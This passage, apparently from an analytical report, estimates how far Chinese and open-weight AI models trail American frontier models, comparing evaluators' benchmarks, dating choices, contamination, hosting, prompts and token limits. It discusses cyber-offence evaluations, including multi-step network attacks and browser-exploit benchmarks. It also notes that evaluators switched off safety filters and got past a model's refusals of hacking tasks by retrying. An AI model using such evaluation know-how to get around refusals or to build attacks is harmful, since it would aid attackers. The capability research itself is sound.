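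The gap between the best scores is most sensitive to new leading models. On 22 April 2026, the best American score was 7.6 points above Kimi K2.6's, which converts to 6.5 months at 14 points a year. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap rose to 10.7 points, or 9.2 months. The look-back lag stayed at about five months because a new record doesn't change when a leading model first reached K2.6's score, so this measure can fail to show a growing lead.

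The look-back lag changes most when the trailing side releases a new model. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and China's look-back lag was 7.1 months. K3 cut it to 4.4 months the next day. The trend-line estimate for 16 July is 8.6 months without K3 and 7.8 with it, because one model only slightly changes a line fitted to twelve models.

scaling01 prefers trend lines for this reason, while conceding that they can hide a real change of pace. K3 scored about three points above the Chinese line, so the trend-line method in effect treats much of its advance as an outlier. That looks a little too cautious. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released on 2 August, also scored more than a point above the line.

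The lag estimated from trend lines also depends on which models and scores go into them and on the shape of the lines. Scaling01's own lines, fitted in July when K3 had a preliminary ECI of 155.5, gave a lag of 6.1 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, which cannot go above 100, scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves instead of straight lines and got 2.9 months, compared with 1.5 months from interpolating between neighbouring models.

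### Why release day flatters the follower

The trailing side usually looks closest to the frontier on the day it releases a better model. Its lag then grows by one day every day until its next improvement. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, it was 5.7 months behind GPT-5, the first American model to reach its score. No Chinese model beat it until 31 March, and by 30 March the lag had grown to 7.7 months. The average lag over that period was 6.7 months.

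If a trailing model is r months behind on release day and its side's next record comes g months later, the average lag over that period is r + g/2 months. The estimates by yaroslavvb include only the 23 of 324 open models that beat every earlier open model, and measure each on its release day, so they capture the lag only at its low points.

In Epoch AI's September data, the twelve record-setting Chinese models were on average 5.2 months behind on their release days. Averaged over every day from DeepSeek-R1's release to K3's, the lag was 5.5 months. The two figures are close because Chinese developers set new records often, sometimes by a fraction of a point. Even the daily average understates how long American models stayed unmatched, since it is measured back to the American record just above the best Chinese score. Chinese models took an average of 6.5 months to match ten American records,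 and that figure excludes the records they have not yet matched.

### Which date to use

A model can have several dates: the end of training, first use inside the company, a preview or announcement, and general release. An open-weight model also has the date its weights become available. Moonshot offered K3 as a service about two weeks before the planned release of its weights, so K3's lag as an open-weight model is about half a month longer than its lag as a Chinese model.

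Counting from a model's announcement instead of its release can add months to the measured lag. Epoch AI's May table lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 for OpenAI's o3, when it was announced, and a release date of 16 April 2025. In the September data, o3 was the first American model to reach the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025. DeepSeek's model was 7.5 months behind counting from o3's release, and 11.4 months behind counting from its announcement, assuming the version OpenAI announced was as capable as the one it released.

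A model's release date can vary between datasets. For the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China lists publication on 25 March and release on 9 April, while the September data use 31 March. A two-week difference hardly affects an average over several years, but it matters more when the lag is only three or four months.

Counting from when a developer's employees first had access to a model, rather than from its public announcement, can change the estimated lag by more than a month. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01 its employees had access from 24 February. Counting from February would lengthen the forecast wait for a Chinese equivalent from 11 months to 12.4. Scaling01 kept the April date because it was unclear whether employees had the same version and because the internal dates of other models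 were unknown. Using an internal date for the leader and a public one for the follower would exaggerate the lag.

The right date to use depends on the purpose of the estimate. Cyber defenders need to know when attackers can get a model, so they should use the date its weights were released. For chip policy, the date training ended would be a better measure of what each country's industry can build, but developers rarely publish it. Public release dates are a workable substitute only if both sides wait about equally long between finishing a model and releasing it.

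### CAISI's trend lines

CAISI estimates the lag in two ways, by matching a Chinese model to an earlier American one with a similar score and by comparing the trend lines for each country. In May 2026, it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to the eight-month-old GPT-5, and its American trend line tended to lead the Chinese one by about eight months. The agreement is reassuring, though the two estimates are not independent because both use the same ability scores.

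According to the July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI fits a separate straight line for each country, using only models with higher estimated ability than any earlier model from that country. A Chinese model can therefore be included in the Chinese line even if it scores well below the best American models. CAISI starts from o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. It fits each line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the models' scores.

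Around each line is a 95% Working–Hotelling band, which shows where the true line could plausibly lie along its whole length. If a proposed straight line leaves the band at any date, CAISI rejects it at the 95% level. The standard formula for the band is:

fitted score at date t ± √(2F) × standard error of the fitted line at t

F is the 95th percentile of the F distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of models on the line. With ten models, the multiplier √(2F) is 2.99, compared with 2.31 for an ordinary 95% interval for the line at a single date. The band is wider because it covers all dates at once. It is narrowest near the average release date and widens towards both ends, so it is relatively wide for the newest models, whose lag readers most want to know.

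The band shows uncertainty in points, and dividing by the line's slope converts it to months. If a line rises 50 points a month, an error of 100 points shifts it sideways by two months. The uncertainty in the lag comes from both countries' lines. CAISI gives no interval for its estimate of an eight-month lag.

Individual models can score above or below a trend line, so a band for the line doesn't show the range of scores to expect from them. Epoch AI publishes such a range for the next frontier model, as a 90% prediction interval. For 9 June 2026, its trend line stood at 162.0 and the interval ran from 158.9 to 166.9. A new frontier model could therefore score about three points below the line or five points above it without contradicting the trend. At the frontier's recent pace, three points is about two and a half months of progress and five points is about four months.

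### The frontier's pace as an exchange rate

The rate for converting points to months changes over time. Epoch AI compared the two years before and after April 2024 and found that the best ECI score had begun to rise about 90% faster. In a later analysis, it found that the frontier gained 6 points a year with non-reasoning models and 14 points a year with reasoning models, starting with o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024. An 8-point gap equals 16 months at the non-reasoning rate and 6.9 months at the reasoning rate.

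A shorter lag in months therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the follower has come closer in capability. If the leader and follower both speed up and the follower stays 8 points behind, the lag in months falls even though the difference in capability is the same. Conversely, a follower that stays six months behind would trail by 3 points at the older pace and by 7 at the newer one. Charts in points and in months can therefore both be accurate while showing opposite trends.

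The rate at which scores rise can change within a year. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If GPT-5 is assumed to match V4 Pro, American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, then 261 in the eleven weeks from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. V4 Pro's 460-point gap to GPT-5.5 would equal about 14 months at the first rate and four and a half months at the second. Three models are too few to establish a rate, which is a good reason to divide the gap by a long-run average or to look back at actual release dates.

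How long the follower will take to close a gap depends on its own rate of progress. K3's 5.2-point gap to Claude Fable 5 equaled 4.4 months of American progress. At the Chinese rate of 10.7 points a year, closing it would take 5.8 months, and Fable 5 had already been out for more than a month.

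## How far behind the measurements put each country's models

Since October 2025, most published estimates have put the best Chinese or open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. That spread is due more to the choice of test than to the date of the estimate.

| Date | Evaluator | Trailing models | Domain | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight, since 2023 | General | Average over score levels | 3.5 |
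| Data to Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese, since 2023 | General | Daily average | 7 (range 4–14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | Similar earlier model, trend lines | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight, Jan–May 2026 | General | Daily average | 4, or 6 without the tie rule |
| Jun 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General (Artificial Analysis) | Looking back | 3.4 |
| Jul 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | Similar earlier model | About 6 |
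| Jul 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Similar earlier model | About 4 |
| Jul 2026 | AISI | Open-weight, released Jan–Sep 2025 | Cyber | Similar earlier model | 6–10 |
| Jul 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Similar earlier model | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| Jul 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | Similar earlier model | 5 on short tasks, at least 7 on a long attack |
| Jul 2026 | scaling01 | Chinese | General | Trend lines | 6.1 on the ECI, 2.9 on Artificial Analysis |
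| Sep 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight | Visual reasoning | One benchmark | About 7 |
| Oct 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Looking back | 6–7 |

### General capability

The Artificial Analysis index puts the general lag at about three months, the ECI at roughly four to seven, and CAISI's scale at six to eight. CAISI's tasks include long programming and hacking jobs, on which Chinese models do worst, and some tests that developers cannot see in advance.

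It is harder to tell whether the general lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models rose from 3.5 to 4 months, but the method changed in between, and the earlier estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. This change is less impressive than it looks, because the two models score about the same outside cyber. In the CAISI report on GLM-5.2, their scores differ by about two percentage points or less on each of the seven non-cyber tests, and V4 Pro is slightly ahead on two. CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December. Had it matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5, the lag would have been ten months. GLM-5.2's better cyber results may have contributed to the later match. CAISI also removed abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done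 badly, from its listed domains, and this may have contributed too.

Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is twice its average for open-weight models over nearly the same period, partly because it measures the two lags differently. For China, it takes the best Chinese model on each day and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no more than one ECI point better. This test is usually stricter than the one for open-weight models, which treats any statistically insignificant difference as a tie.

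The Chinese lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Two months later Meta, an American company, released the open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between open and closed models stayed at zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September, though Chinese models still trailed during those weeks.

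China's lag was above its average again at the end of 2025. By mid-December it was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

A country's lag describes only its best developer. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the next open-weight models, V4 Pro and M3 from the Chinese developer MiniMax, scored 44, according to WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026). That 7-point gap was almost as large as the 9-point gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed model, which scored 60.

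### Where Chinese models trail most

CAISI has found the same order of strengths and weaknesses in each of its evaluations. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model up to then. CAISI didn't give a lag in months, but K2 Thinking scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months older, on both cyber benchmarks and on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. So it was at least five and a half months behind on those three tests. On SMT 2025, a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, it scored 93.1%, ahead of the 91.8% scored by GPT-5, which was three months old.

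The July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. The right-hand column gives the highest score among the three American models in CAISI's table.

| Domain | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| Software | PortBench | 41.7% | 80.1% (Mythos Preview) |
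| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 89.6% (Mythos Preview) |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74.5% | 83.0% (Mythos Preview) |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 91.4% | 95.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 100.0% (GPT-5.5) |

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Models earn partial credit for progress towards a working attack. PortBench is a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

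GLM-5.2's score deficits in cyber were among its largest, but its cyber lag was only about four months, compared with six overall. American models improved very quickly in the spring of 2026, which widened the score gap without lengthening the lag. GLM-5.2 was similar in cyber to Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 February, which had scored 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Eleven weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

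### Short hacking tasks and long attacks

AISI's lag of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each of which calls for a particular skill. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 need one to three years in security
- 19 need three to ten years
- 8 need more than ten years

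Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best models of four months earlier, at all four levels. The match at the top level is the least certain, because that level has only eight tasks and each is worth 12.5 percentage points. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

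Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reads a lag of 4.3 months for GLM-5.2 from AISI's chart. On the chart, V4 Pro falls between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. AISI measures V4 Pro's lag from Opus 4.5, the nearer of the two, and gets five months. Measuring from GPT-5 would give about eight months.

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. AISI published detailed results for one range, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

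V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the cyber frontier even at release. V4 Pro therefore trailed the frontier by at least seven months on this range, so AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months slightly understates the lag. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

AISI internally measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It did not publish the underlying results, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from a change in which models were compared.

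### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and did clearly better. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it was still well below the best American models:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the 32-step range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Not given as one figure |
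| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

K3 also finished the whole range in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the two most reliable had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

The two institutes gave no lag in months, but their earlier results suggest rough limits for it. K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched to Opus 4.6, released on 5 February. K3 scored much lower on ExploitBench than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. An American model therefore probably reached K3's level between those dates, about three to five months before K3's release.

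These limits depend heavily on ExploitBench, the only benchmark used for K3's overall cyber score. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint one, so the same model's result can differ by a few points between reports.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and estimates of how far it trails the frontier in cyber capability range from zero to seven months. At launch, Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. That was higher than the scores of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored below both models in Z.ai's own ExploitBench results.

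Anthropic's test gives a lag of about four months. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. These rates can't be compared with CAISI's 57% for Mythos Preview, which includes partial credit. GLM-5.3 also solved 4% of 100 tasks sampled from a private Anthropic benchmark, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had solved none.

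*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, concludes that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". It also reports that CAISI, in an assessment of 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues that GLM-5.3's release was unsafe. Finding a small gap helps that argument, though it could also make Anthropic's own models less attractive to customers.

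Epoch AI estimates the longest lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on the Cyber ECI, which combines several benchmarks. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's launch is mid-January to mid-February, around the release of Opus 4.6 and before that of Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to general cyber ability, because a single benchmark can reward a skill that a developer has worked on especially hard. Anthropic's result may be more useful for judging the danger of a specific kind of attack, because a model's weakness at other tasks matters little to an attacker who needs a working browser exploit.

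GLM-5.2's cyber lag of four months and GLM-5.3's of six to seven come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew over the summer. GLM-5.3 beat GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's test.

### Why the domains differ

Some of the variation comes from the tests. CAISI's mathematics benchmarks are close to saturated, which hides differences in ability. A six-month lag in software is therefore stronger evidence of a gap than a near-zero lag in mathematics is of equal ability.

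Long tasks have the opposite effect, because small differences in reliability multiply. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed. A model that succeeds at 98% of steps will finish 52% of the time (0.98³²), while one that succeeds at 95% will finish 19% of the time (0.95³²). Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, but the same effect could help explain why GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and fell behind it on the range. AISI says it can't tell from its results whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

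The frontier also moves faster in some domains than in others. On an Epoch AI test that asks models about 60 photos of furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If progress was even, that lag equaled about 36 percentage points, far more than the same lag would in a domain where the frontier moves slowly.

Developers' priorities probably matter as well. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made "every gain" through post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text is trained further on chosen kinds of task. GLM-5.3 came only two months after GLM-5.2 and roughly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A developer behind the frontier can evidently close a gap in one skill much faster than it can close the general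 gap, and its lag in that skill is then a poor guide to its lag in others.

### American open-weight models

American developers also release open-weight models, but for most of the past two years these have been further behind than the Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August 2025, has an ECI of 139.6 in Epoch AI's data, between the company's closed models o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7). Because o1 had come out the previous December, gpt-oss-120b was 7.6 months behind. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released eleven days earlier, was only 3.3 months behind o3, the first American model to exceed its score.

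Raschka's estimates from late 2026 show the same order, but the order can reverse on a single test. On Cybench, one of CAISI's cyber benchmarks, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and the newer Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%.

### Europe and the rest of the world

The estimates in the first table cover only China and the United States, but we can calculate a lag for France from Epoch AI's scores. Mistral AI's closed Mistral Medium 3, released on 7 May 2025, scored 134.2 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data. The first American models to score higher were o1-preview and o1-mini, both released on 12 September 2024, so France was 7.8 months behind. The lag had been shorter six months earlier, when the November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2 was 5.0 months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

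The figure for Mistral Medium 3 is very uncertain. Epoch AI's later data give the model's score a 90% interval of 124.9 to 136.5. A score at the top of that interval would still put the lag at about eight months, but one at the bottom would fall below the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and make the lag 26 months.

France's position since then is unclear because Mistral released a newer version of Mistral Medium 3 in August 2025 that has no score in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. If Mistral Medium 3 had still been France's best model in mid-December 2025, the lag would have grown to 15 months.

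Britain was at the frontier in November 2025 if Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro counts as British.

The United Arab Emirates' entry in the same table is Falcon-40B, an open-weight model from May 2023. It scored 103.5, 22 points below GPT-4, which was then two months old. Epoch AI's scores go back only to January 2023, so there is too little earlier data to convert that gap into months.

These evaluations provide no comparable basis for estimating how far South Korean, Japanese, Indian or Canadian models lag. Developers in those countries could be a few months or more than a year behind the best Chinese models.

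## What makes the measured lag too small or too large

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek published and about eight months behind on CAISI's. Both organisations tested the same model, so the difference comes from which tests they chose and how they ran them. Some of these choices understate the lag and others overstate it.

### Benchmarks chosen by the developer

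A developer can see all its results before choosing which to publish. Leaving out the weak ones shortens the apparent lag, even if every published score is accurate.

The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results, which put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek claimed less in its technical report. In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison, it says that V4 Pro beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks, falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* also takes the report to mean that V4 Pro was comparable to models about half a year old. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree by two to five months, rather than six.

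Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it released Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, on 12. On these results, K3 ranked between the two models and had a look-back lag of 1.2 months, compared with 4.4 months on the ECI. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. None of the 35 tested cyber skills or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark among them. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, K3 initially scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

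Independent scoring doesn't remove this problem. The Artificial Analysis index also put K3 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which gives the same lag of 1.2 months. According to scaling01, agentic work and short programming tasks make up 58% of the index. The gap can also change when the index does. Artificial Analysis later revised its tests, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. One of the added tests measures how often a model makes things up.

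### Public and private tests

The questions and answers in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. Developers can also keep adjusting a model's training until its score on a particular benchmark rises. Either can raise the score by more than it improves the model's performance on other work. If this happens more with trailing models than with leading ones, the measured lag will be too small. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible for open-weight models, which tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

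A 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks put open models four to six months behind closed models on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. These estimates come from roughly 110 measurements of the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross a given score on a benchmark. The score thresholds for each benchmark were usually 5 percentage points apart.

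Doubling every public-benchmark lag on this evidence would be a mistake, because the two groups of tests differ in other ways. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as an effect of privacy. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the ARC-AGI puzzles had passed through closed developers' services, which could have helped closed models. Choosing which results to use also involved judgement, since many benchmarks had not been run on every important model. An AI model made the first decisions about which threshold crossings to count, and the researchers overruled some of its exclusions.

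CAISI's software tests show how hard it is to separate contamination from difficulty. On the public SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. The gap could be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek trained towards the public test, or because PortBench is better at separating strong models from moderately good ones. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41%, almost the same as V4 Pro, which favours the second explanation unless OpenAI trained its small model towards SWE-bench just as heavily.

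Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 falls between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would make it at most two months behind. But it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the four-month-old Opus 4.6. Contamination could explain the discrepancy, but so could a narrow definition of coding.

Private tests can also give a longer lag than a general index does. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models had still not caught up with o1 eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. On the ECI, an open-weight Qwen3 model from July 2025 scores 145.8, three points above o1. WeirdML is only one benchmark with 19 tasks, so its result reflects a particular skill more than the general lag.

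### Models that developers hold back

Public comparisons leave out models that a developer uses only internally or gives to only a few customers. Epoch AI lists this as a second reason why its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low. Leading developers may hold back their best models because of concerns about safety, cost or competition.

Including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, would have increased the American lead by about three points, or nearly three months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI had no score for it, but scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. When Anthropic announced it, the best other American model was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7 in Epoch AI's May data.

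Counting from the date of internal access would have changed K3's look-back lag much less. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview nine days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. If their version was already above K3's level, counting from that date would lengthen K3's lag from 4.4 months to 4.7.

Scaling01 suggests that American developers' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the lag, because their models would be older than Chinese ones when released, but this is a guess. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, which would shorten the lag between what the two countries can build.

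### Hosting

A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model may introduce software errors or compress the model to save memory. Either can lower the model's scores and make the lag look too large.

Poor hosting affects private tests in particular, because evaluators often use third-party hosts to avoid sending their secret questions to a model's developer. For example, Epoch AI's data include versions of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 accessed through the hosting company Fireworks. Poor hosting could therefore explain part of the difference between public and private benchmarks, but there is no good estimate of how many months it adds to the measured lag.

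CAISI avoids third-party hosts by running downloaded weights on cloud servers it controls, but it still has to choose which version of a model to run. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users.

CAISI checked its set-up by repeating tests for which the developer had published scores. It reproduced DeepSeek's result for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. A badly damaged copy would probably have failed these checks, but a slightly damaged one might have passed, since V4 Pro's GPQA score has a margin of about two points either way. The checks also used short questions, so they could have missed any hosting errors that appear only in long sessions with many tool calls.

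Hosting can limit which tests evaluators can run. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, and could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. K3's overall cyber score therefore has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

### Prompts and effort

A model's score depends partly on how the evaluator words the task. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks without Z.ai's recommended prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI published the higher scores.

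By a rough calculation, using the wrong prompt, which is only a few lines long, could add one and a half to three months to GLM-5.2's lag. In a plain average of CAISI's four domains, losing 5 to 10 percentage points in mathematics lowers the average by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On the same measure, V4 Pro scores 67.3 and Opus 4.6 scores 72.7, a gap of 5.3 points before rounding. If V4 Pro is level with GPT-5, American models needed six months to gain those points, or 0.9 points a month. CAISI's statistical fit would give a somewhat different figure.

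The recommended prompt may also have given GLM-5.2 an advantage. The mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro are the same in CAISI's May and July reports, apart from rounding, so CAISI probably didn't retest those models with the new prompt. Nobody knows whether similar instructions would have helped them.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. It includes testing different prompts, giving the model suitable tools and adjusting the software that runs it. AISI did no special elicitation for open-weight models and says its results probably understate their maximum ability slightly. The same problem can affect closed models, but American developers can tune their own products before release, while users of an open model often have to do this work themselves.

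CAISI gave all the models in its agentic tests the same basic software, which lets a model reason, use a tool, read the result and repeat. This makes the comparison fairer but can lower all their scores. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified results tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token limits. Comparing DeepSeek's own score for V4 Pro with CAISI's score for GPT-5.5 would therefore underestimate the gap.

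### Safeguards

CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public versions have these safeguards, which are separate filters that can block a request or an answer. The Chinese models had no such filters when CAISI ran them on its own servers. All the models kept their trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Switching off the filters is the right way to measure what models can do, because a blocked request doesn't show how capable a model is. But the result overstates how far open models trail closed ones in what ordinary users can get from them. An attacker may find a weaker model that answers more useful than a stronger one that doesn't. CAISI's reports don't compare the same model's capability scores with the filters on and off, so we can't express the effect in months.

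Refusals can lower an open model's score too. V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering software, and AISI got around this by retrying. Whether a model refuses also depends on how the task is worded. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the tasks that asked it to develop an exploit over many steps. An evaluator that worded its capability tests as openly criminal requests would measure too large a lag.

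### Token limits

Long tasks need a limit on how much a model can read and write. CAISI uses a weighted total:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input counts text again each time the model rereads it at a later step. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct tokens, with a total input of 10 million. It has used 415,000 weighted tokens, made up of 100,000 for output, 115,000 for distinct input and 200,000 for total input. CAISI's limit was 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and 1 million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

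The same limit disadvantages a model more if it needs more tokens to reach an answer. Scaling01 says K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. If so, a tight limit would exaggerate its lag. A dollar limit would have a different effect because it would allow a cheaper model more tokens.

Token limits seem to have made little difference to AISI's estimates, since raising the limit on short hacking tasks did not change which closed models the open models matched. On the long network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It stalled at step 11, and more tokens might have helped it go further, but it had not been slow to reach that step.

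### Objections to CAISI's report on V4 Pro

CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro can be questioned because outsiders can't inspect two of its nine benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set. With each domain weighted equally, V4 Pro averages 7.7 percentage points below Opus 4.6 on all nine benchmarks, but 4.0 points below it on the seven public ones. Removing the cyber benchmark as well leaves the models almost level, at 84.1 and 84.7.

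On public tests outside cybersecurity, CAISI's results were much the same as DeepSeek's. CAISI found a longer lag because of the two private benchmarks and CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro's score is partly an estimate. AISI's separate hacking tests support the cybersecurity result but can't confirm the results for abstract reasoning or software.

Keeping a test private helps protect it from contamination, but not equally for every developer's models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so the questions it sent to those models left its control. This would give the American companies an advantage only if they obtained the questions and trained on them. CAISI describes both private benchmarks as uncontaminated but notes that a few third parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions.

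The other objection is that CAISI is part of the US government and evaluates a rival country's models. Its 2025 announcement about DeepSeek had "Shortcomings and Risks" in the title and reported that the models CAISI tested lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The agency might prefer tests on which American models do well, even if it scores the tests honestly.

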